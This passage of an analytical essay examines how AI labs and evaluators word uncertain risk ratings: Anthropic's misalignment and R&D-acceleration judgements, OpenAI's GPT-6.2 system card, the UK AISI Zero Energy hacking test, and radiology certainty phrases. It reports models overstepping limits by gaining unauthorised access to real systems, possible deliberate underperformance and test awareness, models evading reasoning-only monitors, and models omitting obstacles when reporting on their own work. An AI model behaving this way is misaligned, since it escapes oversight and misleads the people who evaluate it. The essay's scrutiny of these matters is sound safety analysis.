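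METR agreed with the conclusion but used inconsistent wording. It called the risk "low" in the summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low" later in the review, and "low" again in the next paragraph. METR apparently saw no need to distinguish the two. Ten months later, most news coverage of Anthropic's August 2026 report led with the difference between "low" and "very low".

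METR also thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's behaviour might be overconfident. It asked Anthropic to state which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which findings would change the conclusions if they proved wrong.

In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the misalignment risk "very low". The strongest model in that report was Claude Opus 4.6. METR put its time horizon at about 12 hours, so Anthropic could no longer take much reassurance from the model being unreliable on tasks longer than tens of minutes. One of the original reasons for the rating had largely gone, but readers could not have learned this from the rating, because it had not changed.

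### What the words measure

By August, Anthropic had a more formal argument. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, works through it claim by claim. Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its precautions fail to prevent, and divides it by kind of misalignment: known, unknown and pervasive (present in a broad range of situations), and unknown and context-dependent (present only in some). Each kind contributes

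probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

and the total risk is the sum of the three products. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity, which is true whatever the numbers are, but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

Anthropic described the terms in words, not numbers. For example, it called expected harm from known misalignment "low" and said catastrophic harm from it is "likely to be mitigated". If "likely" means 70%, 30% of the harm remains, and if it means 90%, 10% remains. Two readers who accept the whole argument can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of three after this one step.

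Probability words are even harder to combine. Anthropic supports its claim that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, each based on one kind of evidence. It judges such misalignment "unlikely" from experience with earlier models alone, and also from the results of alignment tests alone. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" from experience with deliberately adversarial training alone, and also from how it trained the models in question.

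Four weaker statements can add up to a stronger one if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose a reader would start at even odds, takes "unlikely" to mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%, and treats each line of evidence as independent. The odds multiply:

(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² ≈ 0.018

This gives a probability of just under 2%, which most people would call very unlikely. But if all four lines of argument depend on the same thing, such as Anthropic's ability to recognise misalignment, the last three add nothing and the probability stays at 20%. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Mowshowitz believes the claim but finds two of the four arguments hard to evaluate for outsiders, who are the report's intended readers.

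It is also easy to forget that a "low" expected harm is not the same as a low probability. A 1-in-10,000 chance of an event that kills a million people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. The pilot team had rated the risk of actions that contribute to a catastrophe, which sounds like a probability, while the August definition multiplies probability by harm. Neither gives a unit, so it's hard to tell whether the February and August ratings are on the same scale. (Some other fields attach numerical ranges to such words.)

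### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concluded that its combined claims made the misalignment risk very low, but it raised its rating to "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations" and maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the older rating.

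Two disclosures fit that description. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. The models could reach the internet through an outside firm's misconfigured test environment. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. In all these cases the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

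Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier system cards, so the incidents should have changed its view of the models less than its view of itself. Mowshowitz points out that a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. It may well have missed other problems too.

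The Next Web's account is that Anthropic raised the rating "to reflect uncertainty, not new evidence". The two are difficult to separate, because evidence that an argument may be unsound is also evidence about the risk. Suppose a developer's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% if it is sound, and suppose the chance is 5% if the argument has a serious flaw. When the developer thinks a flaw is 5% likely, the overall chance is

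0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

If an embarrassing incident raises the likelihood of a flaw to 10%, the overall chance becomes

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

The risk has risen by about 70%, even though the developer's argument is unchanged. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. This is typical of very small risks, because a good argument can make the risk tiny if it is right but can't reduce the risk that comes from its being wrong. Anthropic was therefore right to let its doubt change the rating, and could reasonably have done so earlier.

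Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating, and says he would have chosen it even if he had found all the claims convincing. He also points out that "very low" may never have been available, because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Either that risk doesn't belong in the total, or Anthropic used "low" in different senses.

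Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, had it check the draft report for omissions and misrepresentations, and published the result. The review, which took 24 minutes, described the change of rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing some of them in more detail.

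A model's review of an assessment of itself is weak evidence that the assessment is sound, and the review opens by disclosing this conflict of interest. The news of the disagreement is more useful, because Anthropic's readers learned from it that "low" was a compromise between people who had seen the same evidence. The parents in Davis's polio study never learned what the doctors privately believed.

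Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, called their review "relatively lightweight". In response to Anthropic's feedback, they made small changes to the wording and improved a point of method. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) presents the review as METR questioning the report's methodology. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its conclusions followed from its evidence but had little chance of discovering anything Anthropic had left out or did not know. Anthropic had made such an omission about biological weapons in February.

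### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic introduced its biological-weapons filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. From that month until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with a model as well as rate its answers.

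The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so Anthropic had no record of suspicious exchanges to review. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

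After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during the eleven months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world.

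That conclusion is probably right, because most of the conversations were short and a person planning an attack would have had little reason to join an exercise meant to provoke harmful answers. But the check was less thorough than the figure of 133 million suggests. Staff found nothing concerning in 30 random transcripts, but at 95% confidence, up to about 35 of the 378 could still be concerning. Staff also read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could not have caught anything it missed.

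In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". It now says the risk was "low" at the time, and that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The Nimrod safety case contained a similar error, which stated that the aircraft had a fire suppression system in a compartment that had none. As far as is known, Anthropic found its error before anyone was hurt. It also corrected the rating in public, which The Next Web rightly calls uncommon.

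Anthropic also concluded more broadly that there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another example came that same month, in April, when an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work. The models included Claude Mythos Preview, which was reachable without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but access had been possible for several weeks by then.

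The report contains a less prominent change to the rules on biology. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to concern AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now concerns AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic states that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. They could well have met the old one. Mowshowitz considers expert substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. He also thinks developers should need much stronger reasons to loosen a limit when a model is about to reach it.

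Even a close reader can lose track of the ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report, states that two of four ratings rose and that the one for automated research stayed at "low", though with "noticeably less conviction". But in February Anthropic had argued that this risk was "very low", as METR recorded in its May review. The commentator seems to have missed the change, or to have treated "very low" and "low" as the same rating, as METR itself had done in 2025.

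### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second close call concerned the threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the threshold's two conditions in the version of the policy that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI doing research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

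Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the work that researchers get done. Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities grow partly because companies buy more computing power, which AI hasn't accelerated. The rest of the growth, from better methods, would therefore have to run perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this to between 2 and 3 times to allow for doubt about the size and causes of the speed-up. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so

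increase in labour = (increase in rate of discovery)² = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra then argues that ideas get harder to find as research proceeds, and estimates roughly a tenfold increase today. She calls the figure very uncertain, as it must be, because squaring a number magnifies its error. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift, which is consistent with her estimate, but METR's earlier trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. By this reasoning, a company that has reached the threshold has already greatly changed how it works.

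In the public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two, and that Anthropic thought this guess was more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

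The estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's later estimate of the acceleration had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. If the 1.97 estimate were equally uncertain, and the true value were as likely to be above it as below it, the true value would have about a 47% chance of exceeding 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. Even so, the claim "not yet by a factor of 2" seems to have had a fair chance of being false when Anthropic published it.

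The answer also depends on the baseline, which the policy defines in words. Suppose a model's score on some index now rises by 30 points a year. If the fastest sustained rate before AI helped was 16 points a year, progress is 1.9 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If that rate was 14 points, progress is 2.1 times as fast, which is above it. Someone has to decide when AI began "contributing much", and moving that date by a few months could change the result.

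Anthropic can fairly reply that its public sentence matched its best guess. The policy's test is what the company observes or expects, and Anthropic expected 1.97, which is below 2. It would also have been odd to announce that it had crossed a line it thought it had probably not crossed.

But the report could have said "probably a little under 2, and possibly over", which gives both the best guess and the doubt in about as many words. The private version shows that Anthropic knew this, so the doubt was lost between two versions of the same document. Anthropic had also treated a similar doubt differently a year earlier, when it gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. "It seems plausible we do exceed" would have met that standard.

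One explanation is that the two August judgements had different consequences. A rating can move from "very low" to "low" without anything else happening, whereas crossing a capability threshold is supposed to lead to action. A graded scale also leaves room for doubt that a threshold doesn't allow. There is no evidence that Anthropic chose its wording for either reason, but in any such document, yes-or-no conclusions close to a threshold deserve the closest scrutiny.

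### What METR concluded

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

These two findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. For the same reason, a false alarm does less harm than a late one, and doubt about whether a model has reached an early-warning threshold should count in favour of giving the warning. In its public sentence, Anthropic resolved that doubt against giving the warning.

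The finding also came late, as METR's review came 16 weeks after the date the report covers. If Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, they made as much progress in that time as they would previously have made in about 32 weeks, and they had already been stronger than anything the public could use. Mowshowitz complained in the summer about a much shorter delay, the month between the coverage date and publication.

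METR released a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and talked to researchers who could explain them. They did not ask to use the unreleased models and were not offered the chance. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result is that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI.

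The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up in progress on this index at about 1.9 times. The figure in an earlier system card was about 1.7, and it rose because the newer estimate includes recent models that Anthropic uses internally. Someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

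The index doesn't capture every relevant capability. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on it, which Mowshowitz equates to roughly a month of progress. On a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, which is closer to what the threshold is about, the gap looks much larger: Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. But the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on that test, higher than Mythos 5, so it is hard to know how much weight to give Model 2's 12.5-point gain.

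An acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times ranges from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it. "About twice" reasonably summarizes the middle of that range, but it is also the threshold, so a reader could easily mistake a rough estimate for a finding that Anthropic had reached that threshold.

Other people generally stated the result more firmly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". In Brinsa's summary, most of the METR staff who worked on the study judged this pace likely for progress on well-specified tasks. A one-sentence summary has no room for all of that, but leaving it out turned what most of the team thought likely into a fact about the company, and progress on one kind of task into progress in general.

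Cotra concluded from the public text and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed", whereas the METR team had called a crossing by July plausible. She works at METR, but she took no part in the study, had not read the unredacted version and was writing for herself. Part of the difference is timing, since she was writing in November, after more months of fast progress. But she was also more certain than her colleagues despite having seen less of the evidence, which broadly fits MacKenzie's certainty trough. Anthropic had also changed its position by then, saying in a securities filing quoted by Cotra that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

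Mowshowitz was surprised that others were surprised by all this. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. If so, some of the overconfident claims before November came from people who worry about AI a great deal. Experts outside the companies had been too sure that progress was not accelerating, partly because the models that showed the acceleration were not public.

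### Evidence the public cannot see

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". Anthropic's reason, as quoted by METR, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

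The reason has some merit. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research twice as fast, publishing them would help its competitors do the same, which anyone worried about the speed of AI progress should want to avoid. Anthropic would also lose its lead by publishing them. Because safety and commercial interests both favor redaction, an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to a particular redaction.

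A year earlier, Anthropic had made relatively small redactions to its pilot report, covering matters such as how it filters training data. METR compared the full and public versions and judged the redactions reasonable, with only a few material to its assessment. Disclosure was much easier then, largely because of the subject. A company can argue that a model is too unreliable to cause a catastrophe without revealing much, but an argument about how quickly it is improving its models relies largely on trade secrets.

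Readers of the November study therefore have to take most of the case on trust. The second of the threshold's two conditions is that AI is causing the continued acceleration, and Cotra notes that METR's reasons for believing this are redacted. Mowshowitz suspects that the index is just the case METR could make in public, and that METR has a stronger one that it couldn't publish. He may be right, but METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it.

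This is only partly uncertainty absorption. METR had to leave out much of the evidence, but it passed on the doubts and stated how much was missing.

Critics doubt that an evaluator in this position is independent. Brinsa argues that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic "kept control of the evidence", because the company could refuse individual requests and redact the answers. METR says the access exceeded its expectations. METR also discloses on its website that Anthropic and other companies have given it access and computing credit.

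METR's record with Anthropic counts somewhat in its favor. It found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and in November it contradicted the company on the most sensitive question in the August report. The second disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic had already conceded in the private report that exceeding a factor of two was plausible. METR's main contribution was to make that concession public. Nobody outside the company could have done so without seeing the private report, so the correction depended on the same access that makes critics suspicious.

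The terms of each review matter more than the good faith of the people involved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review. For the November review, its stated right was to redact non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Such disclosures help readers take missing information into account.

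Other people could check METR's work without publishing the secrets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request an external review of a Risk Report. It had not requested one of the August report, and Mowshowitz wants it to do so next time at the very least. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, which Mowshowitz supports. Brinsa wants an audit that a second team could run. Two teams with the same access, working separately, would show how much "about twice" depends on who reads the evidence, and they could report that without revealing any redacted figures.

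## OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card and the UK AI Security Institute's test

Anthropic gave a close result the more reassuring reading when it wrote "not yet by a factor of 2". OpenAI mostly chose the more cautious rating that autumn. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI tracks three kinds of danger and has two thresholds, High and Critical, of which Critical is the higher.

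| Category | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Levels for which the card lists tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | High and Critical |
| Cybersecurity | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | High | Below High | High |

In the card, OpenAI groups its tests by the level they are relevant to and labels the rest "informational", so someone who disputes a rating at least knows which tests to look at. This improves on the 2025 o3 card, which gave four biology results without explaining how they led to the conclusion.

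OpenAI defines its capability levels in words, so knowing which tests it ran doesn't tell a reader what score would have changed the rating. *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* (ptd, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a model rated High in self-improvement has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer, compared with 2024. No benchmark measures impact in those terms, so someone at OpenAI has to judge whether a model's test results amount to it.

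This matters most for Sol, because "does not reach the High threshold" is a rule-out claim. On a general ability index quoted by ptd, Astra scored 62.1 and Sol 57.3. The index doesn't measure AI research specifically, and Sol may be much weaker than Astra in that area. But if the two models are about as close in research as they are in general, the High threshold falls within a fairly narrow gap between them. The card also lists no separate tests for Critical self-improvement, so readers have little evidence of how far Astra is from that level.

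### Biology: High, and probably not Critical

The biology results hardly changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the card as showing slightly worse scores than before on the tests for High capability and a small net gain on the tests for Critical. He doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating, but is "not so confident that they don't".

Outside testers found much the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points higher than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. The expert baseline is 21.6%. The new model also improved slightly on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised questions. SecureBio described these results as "mixed changes", with no distinct step up, and noted that the scores exclude questions the model refused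 to answer. The scores therefore measure what the model knows, and an ordinary user would get less help with the safeguards on.

OpenAI also ran some newer tests that it calls exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have looked up the answers. The design is clever, but "exploratory" seems the right label because 21 results is a small sample.

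Mowshowitz worries that Astra may have recognised these tests and underperformed on purpose, though he says this comes more from a general concern about such behaviour than from the scores. OpenAI reports in the card that Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than its predecessor did. A flat score could therefore mean either that the model has not improved or that it is hiding the improvement. Settling this would take a different kind of test, because the worry remains whether scores rise or fall.

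### Cybersecurity: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. OpenAI also gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish when given only a high-level goal.

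In August 2026, OpenAI said that, based on test results and expert assessments, "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". When it released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards, it stated outright that the model met the threshold.

Some of the published evidence for that model supports a weaker claim. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one exploit-writing benchmark and 42.4% on another, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But both benchmarks start from known software flaws, whereas the first condition is about unknown ones. The outside firm Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

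Both of OpenAI's conditions require hardened targets. OpenAI may have seen a success in another test, which the failures in Irregular's tests wouldn't refute, and the two companies may define "hardened" differently. But based on Irregular's evidence alone, "cannot rule out" would have been the better phrase.

### Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published much stronger evidence on 1 December. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results on the hardest one.

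AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and built it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had none. Constantin (2026) reports the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
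|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The models' task was easier because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. The results are fairly good evidence that the models meet the second condition. The models worked without human help on a network that follows many recommended defences, and AISI saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen before in its simulated networks. The test is weak evidence for the first condition because it covered one simulated network, not many real critical systems. A Critical rating requires only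 one of the two conditions, so OpenAI's rating looks reasonable if an undefended network can count as a hardened target.

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical at least ten weeks before AISI published its test results. The best public evidence for that rating came out after OpenAI had made it, as happened with Anthropic's "very low" claim in February.

### What a success proves

Doubts such as poor elicitation or deliberate failure weaken a claim that a model lacks a capability, but they don't apply when the model succeeds. Better tools could only have made Astra faster, and a model that was holding back would not have got in. Astra's awareness of tests makes its biology scores hard to interpret but does little to weaken the cyber result. It raises more doubt about whether Astra would attack a real network than about whether it could.

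Successes can mislead in other ways. The scoring may be wrong, the answer may have leaked, or the test may be easier than its designers thought, as it was at AISI because of the setup error. Twelve more runs on a corrected network would cost about $2,000 at the median price and would show how much the head start mattered.

Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%, and that bound applies only to this network, with this error in it. All 23 successes by the two models came on the same network, so as evidence about other networks they are closer to one observation than to 23.

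The largest gap in the evidence is that the test had no defenders. Suppose, as an invented example, that a break-in takes 20 steps that a security team might notice, and that being noticed once ends the attempt. If the team has a 2% chance of noticing each step, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%. If the chance is 10%, the probability falls to 0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%. What AISI saw is compatible with both figures.

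Even a 12% success rate would be alarming at $168 an attempt, because each success would cost about $1,400. That figure assumes that defenders learn nothing from the failed attempts and that the attacker has a version of the model with its safeguards off, which the public does not have. But many real companies have never had a national agency review their network, and some would be easier targets than Zero Energy even with staff on watch.

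### "In five hours"

Claims of danger can lose their qualifications too, and in this case the institute was the first to drop them. The abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), mentions the disabled safeguards but leaves out the absent defenders and the setup error. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, posted on X that the models "blew through" the new tests the first time, and gave no conditions.

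De Zoete runs the organisation that did the test, so his post looks like a counterexample to MacKenzie's certainty trough. But a chief executive who reads the team's results may be more like MacKenzie's officials than the engineers.

Headline writers then picked the most dramatic number, the time of the fastest of 12 runs. Both Constantin's headline and that of Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, give the time as five hours, but the median run took almost three times as long. A headline in Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) announced that ChatGPT had broken "British security" in five hours. The test used a research version of the model with its safeguards off, not the public product, and the target was a simulated company network, not Britain's defences. The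 page's summary does describe a test environment.

Other outlets were more careful. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) made a claim only about the test, and that claim is true. The summary of *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) kept the word "simulated" and attributed the finding to AISI. Constantin mentioned the disabled safeguards immediately below the headline and gave the setup error its own subheading.

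Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) did best. Its opening paragraph states all three conditions in one 30-word sentence, then explains that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Lack of space is therefore a poor excuse for leaving out the conditions, at least in the body of an article.

An exaggerated warning can do harm even though it errs on the side of caution. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the test by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which is sensible whether the true success rate against a defended network is 12% or 67%. But of the three conditions, the absence of defenders is the one a company can change. A manager who reads only that AI breaks the best defences in five hours might decide that paying people to watch the network is pointless, though the test provides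 no evidence on whether it is.

### Mowshowitz's criticisms

Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra is High in self-improvement when it could have avoided the question, and for reporting plainly that the new models had become easier to talk out of their refusals before OpenAI adjusted them. His complaints are mostly about what OpenAI concludes from its alignment tests and what it plans to do.

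OpenAI reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of those tests, although they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. Mowshowitz replies that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument is good for the same reason that Apollo withheld its verdict on Claude Opus 4.6.

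He states some of his other claims more confidently than his evidence supports. From the signs of test awareness in two successive models, he concludes it is "safe to assume" that future Astras will always detect when someone is testing them, unless OpenAI changes course. He may be right, but two models are limited evidence of a trend. He also thinks that monitoring a model's written reasoning already has, or soon will have, little value where it matters.

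The card contains a partial answer to that last point. OpenAI acknowledges that in some sabotage and sandbox tests, Astra evaded monitors that read only its reasoning more often than earlier models did. It rarely evaded monitors that also saw everything it did. Mowshowitz accepts this "for now", but how long it will last is still in dispute, and OpenAI's results can't settle that. He also doubts that the extra monitoring OpenAI has introduced would be enough "if it mattered most".

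SecureBio had a narrower complaint and got a quicker result. It tested an early version of Astra with the external biological filters switched off, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help evading DNA order screening. Earlier models had refused every request, but this one refused only 2.1%. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. With the filters still off, the corrected model refused every request.

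## Fixed categories for doubt in medicine and how readers use them

A doubt stated in an ordinary sentence, like the conditions AISI attached to its hacking test, is easy to leave out. Several branches of medicine have given doubt standard wording, so that anyone who passes on a result also passes on a category. Radiologists have lists of approved phrases, geneticists sort gene variants into five classes, and writers of treatment guidelines grade their evidence on a four-step scale. The doctors whom Fox and Katz described decided in each conversation how much doubt to show, but with these systems part of that decision is made in advance.

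### What "cannot exclude" means to different readers

A radiologist often doesn't meet the person who acts on the report, so has to convey certainty through phrases such as "suspicious for", "may represent" and "cannot exclude". "Cannot exclude" is probably the least informative, because a scan can rarely exclude a disease completely.

A presentation from the American College of Radiology cites a 2003 survey in which radiologists and referring doctors agreed little on how to rank 12 common terms. Health Imaging reports that in a later survey at Madigan Army Medical Center in Washington State, radiologists and emergency doctors differed significantly on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with". The researchers thought that ordinary professional language might communicate certainty reliably.

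Surveys that compare group averages can miss disagreement between individuals. *Communication in radiology*, a survey at a cancer centre, found that radiologists gave "suggestive of" an average score of 7.8 and referring doctors gave it 7.6, but individual answers varied widely. Suppose half of all radiologists use "possible" to mean 30% and half use it to mean 70%, and the doctors who read their reports are split the same way. Both groups average 50%, but in half of all cases the reader misreads the radiologist's estimate by 40 percentage points.

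Patients, who increasingly read their own reports, differ more clearly from radiologists in how they interpret these phrases. In *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists*, Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues (2017) gave both groups various phrases and asked how likely each made it that a patient's cancer had spread. According to AuntMinnie's *For the patient's sake, radiology reports must be clear*, 115 patients and 59 radiologists answered, choosing from five levels of likelihood. Radiologists read most of the phrases as more certain than patients did. But patients read "cannot be excluded" as more certain than radiologists did, so a patient who reads it may be more frightened than the radiologist intended.

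### Tying phrases to percentages

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, introduced a fixed list of phrases for expressing diagnostic certainty in 2009. *How sure are you, doctor?* (Panicek and Hricak) explains that the hospital includes the list in every radiology report so readers don't have to remember it. A Brazilian panel later adapted the list. In the version described in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication* (Horvat, Moraes and colleagues, 2026), "consistent with" means a likelihood of more than 90%, "suggestive of" about 75%, "possible" about 50% and "less likely" under 25%.

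Lists like these make wording more uniform, but there is less evidence that they improve care. More than 88% of the Brazilian panel thought a report using the new vocabulary was better for guiding decisions. But they compared only two versions of one patient's report, and the new version was also shorter and better organised, so the vocabulary may not be the reason for their preference. The lists also differ. An American panel's "2025 Certainty Scale" uses "very likely" for anything above 95% and "equivocal" for 25% to 75%.

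*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) includes that scale and an example of what a category can add. A radiologist who sees a simple 4 cm cyst on the ovary of a woman past menopause could write "cancer cannot be excluded". Under a standard system for ovarian scans, the radiologist would instead put the cyst in category 2, "almost certainly benign", with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%. Both statements are true, but only the second helps the woman and her doctor decide whether to operate.

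### What surgeons did with indeterminate scans

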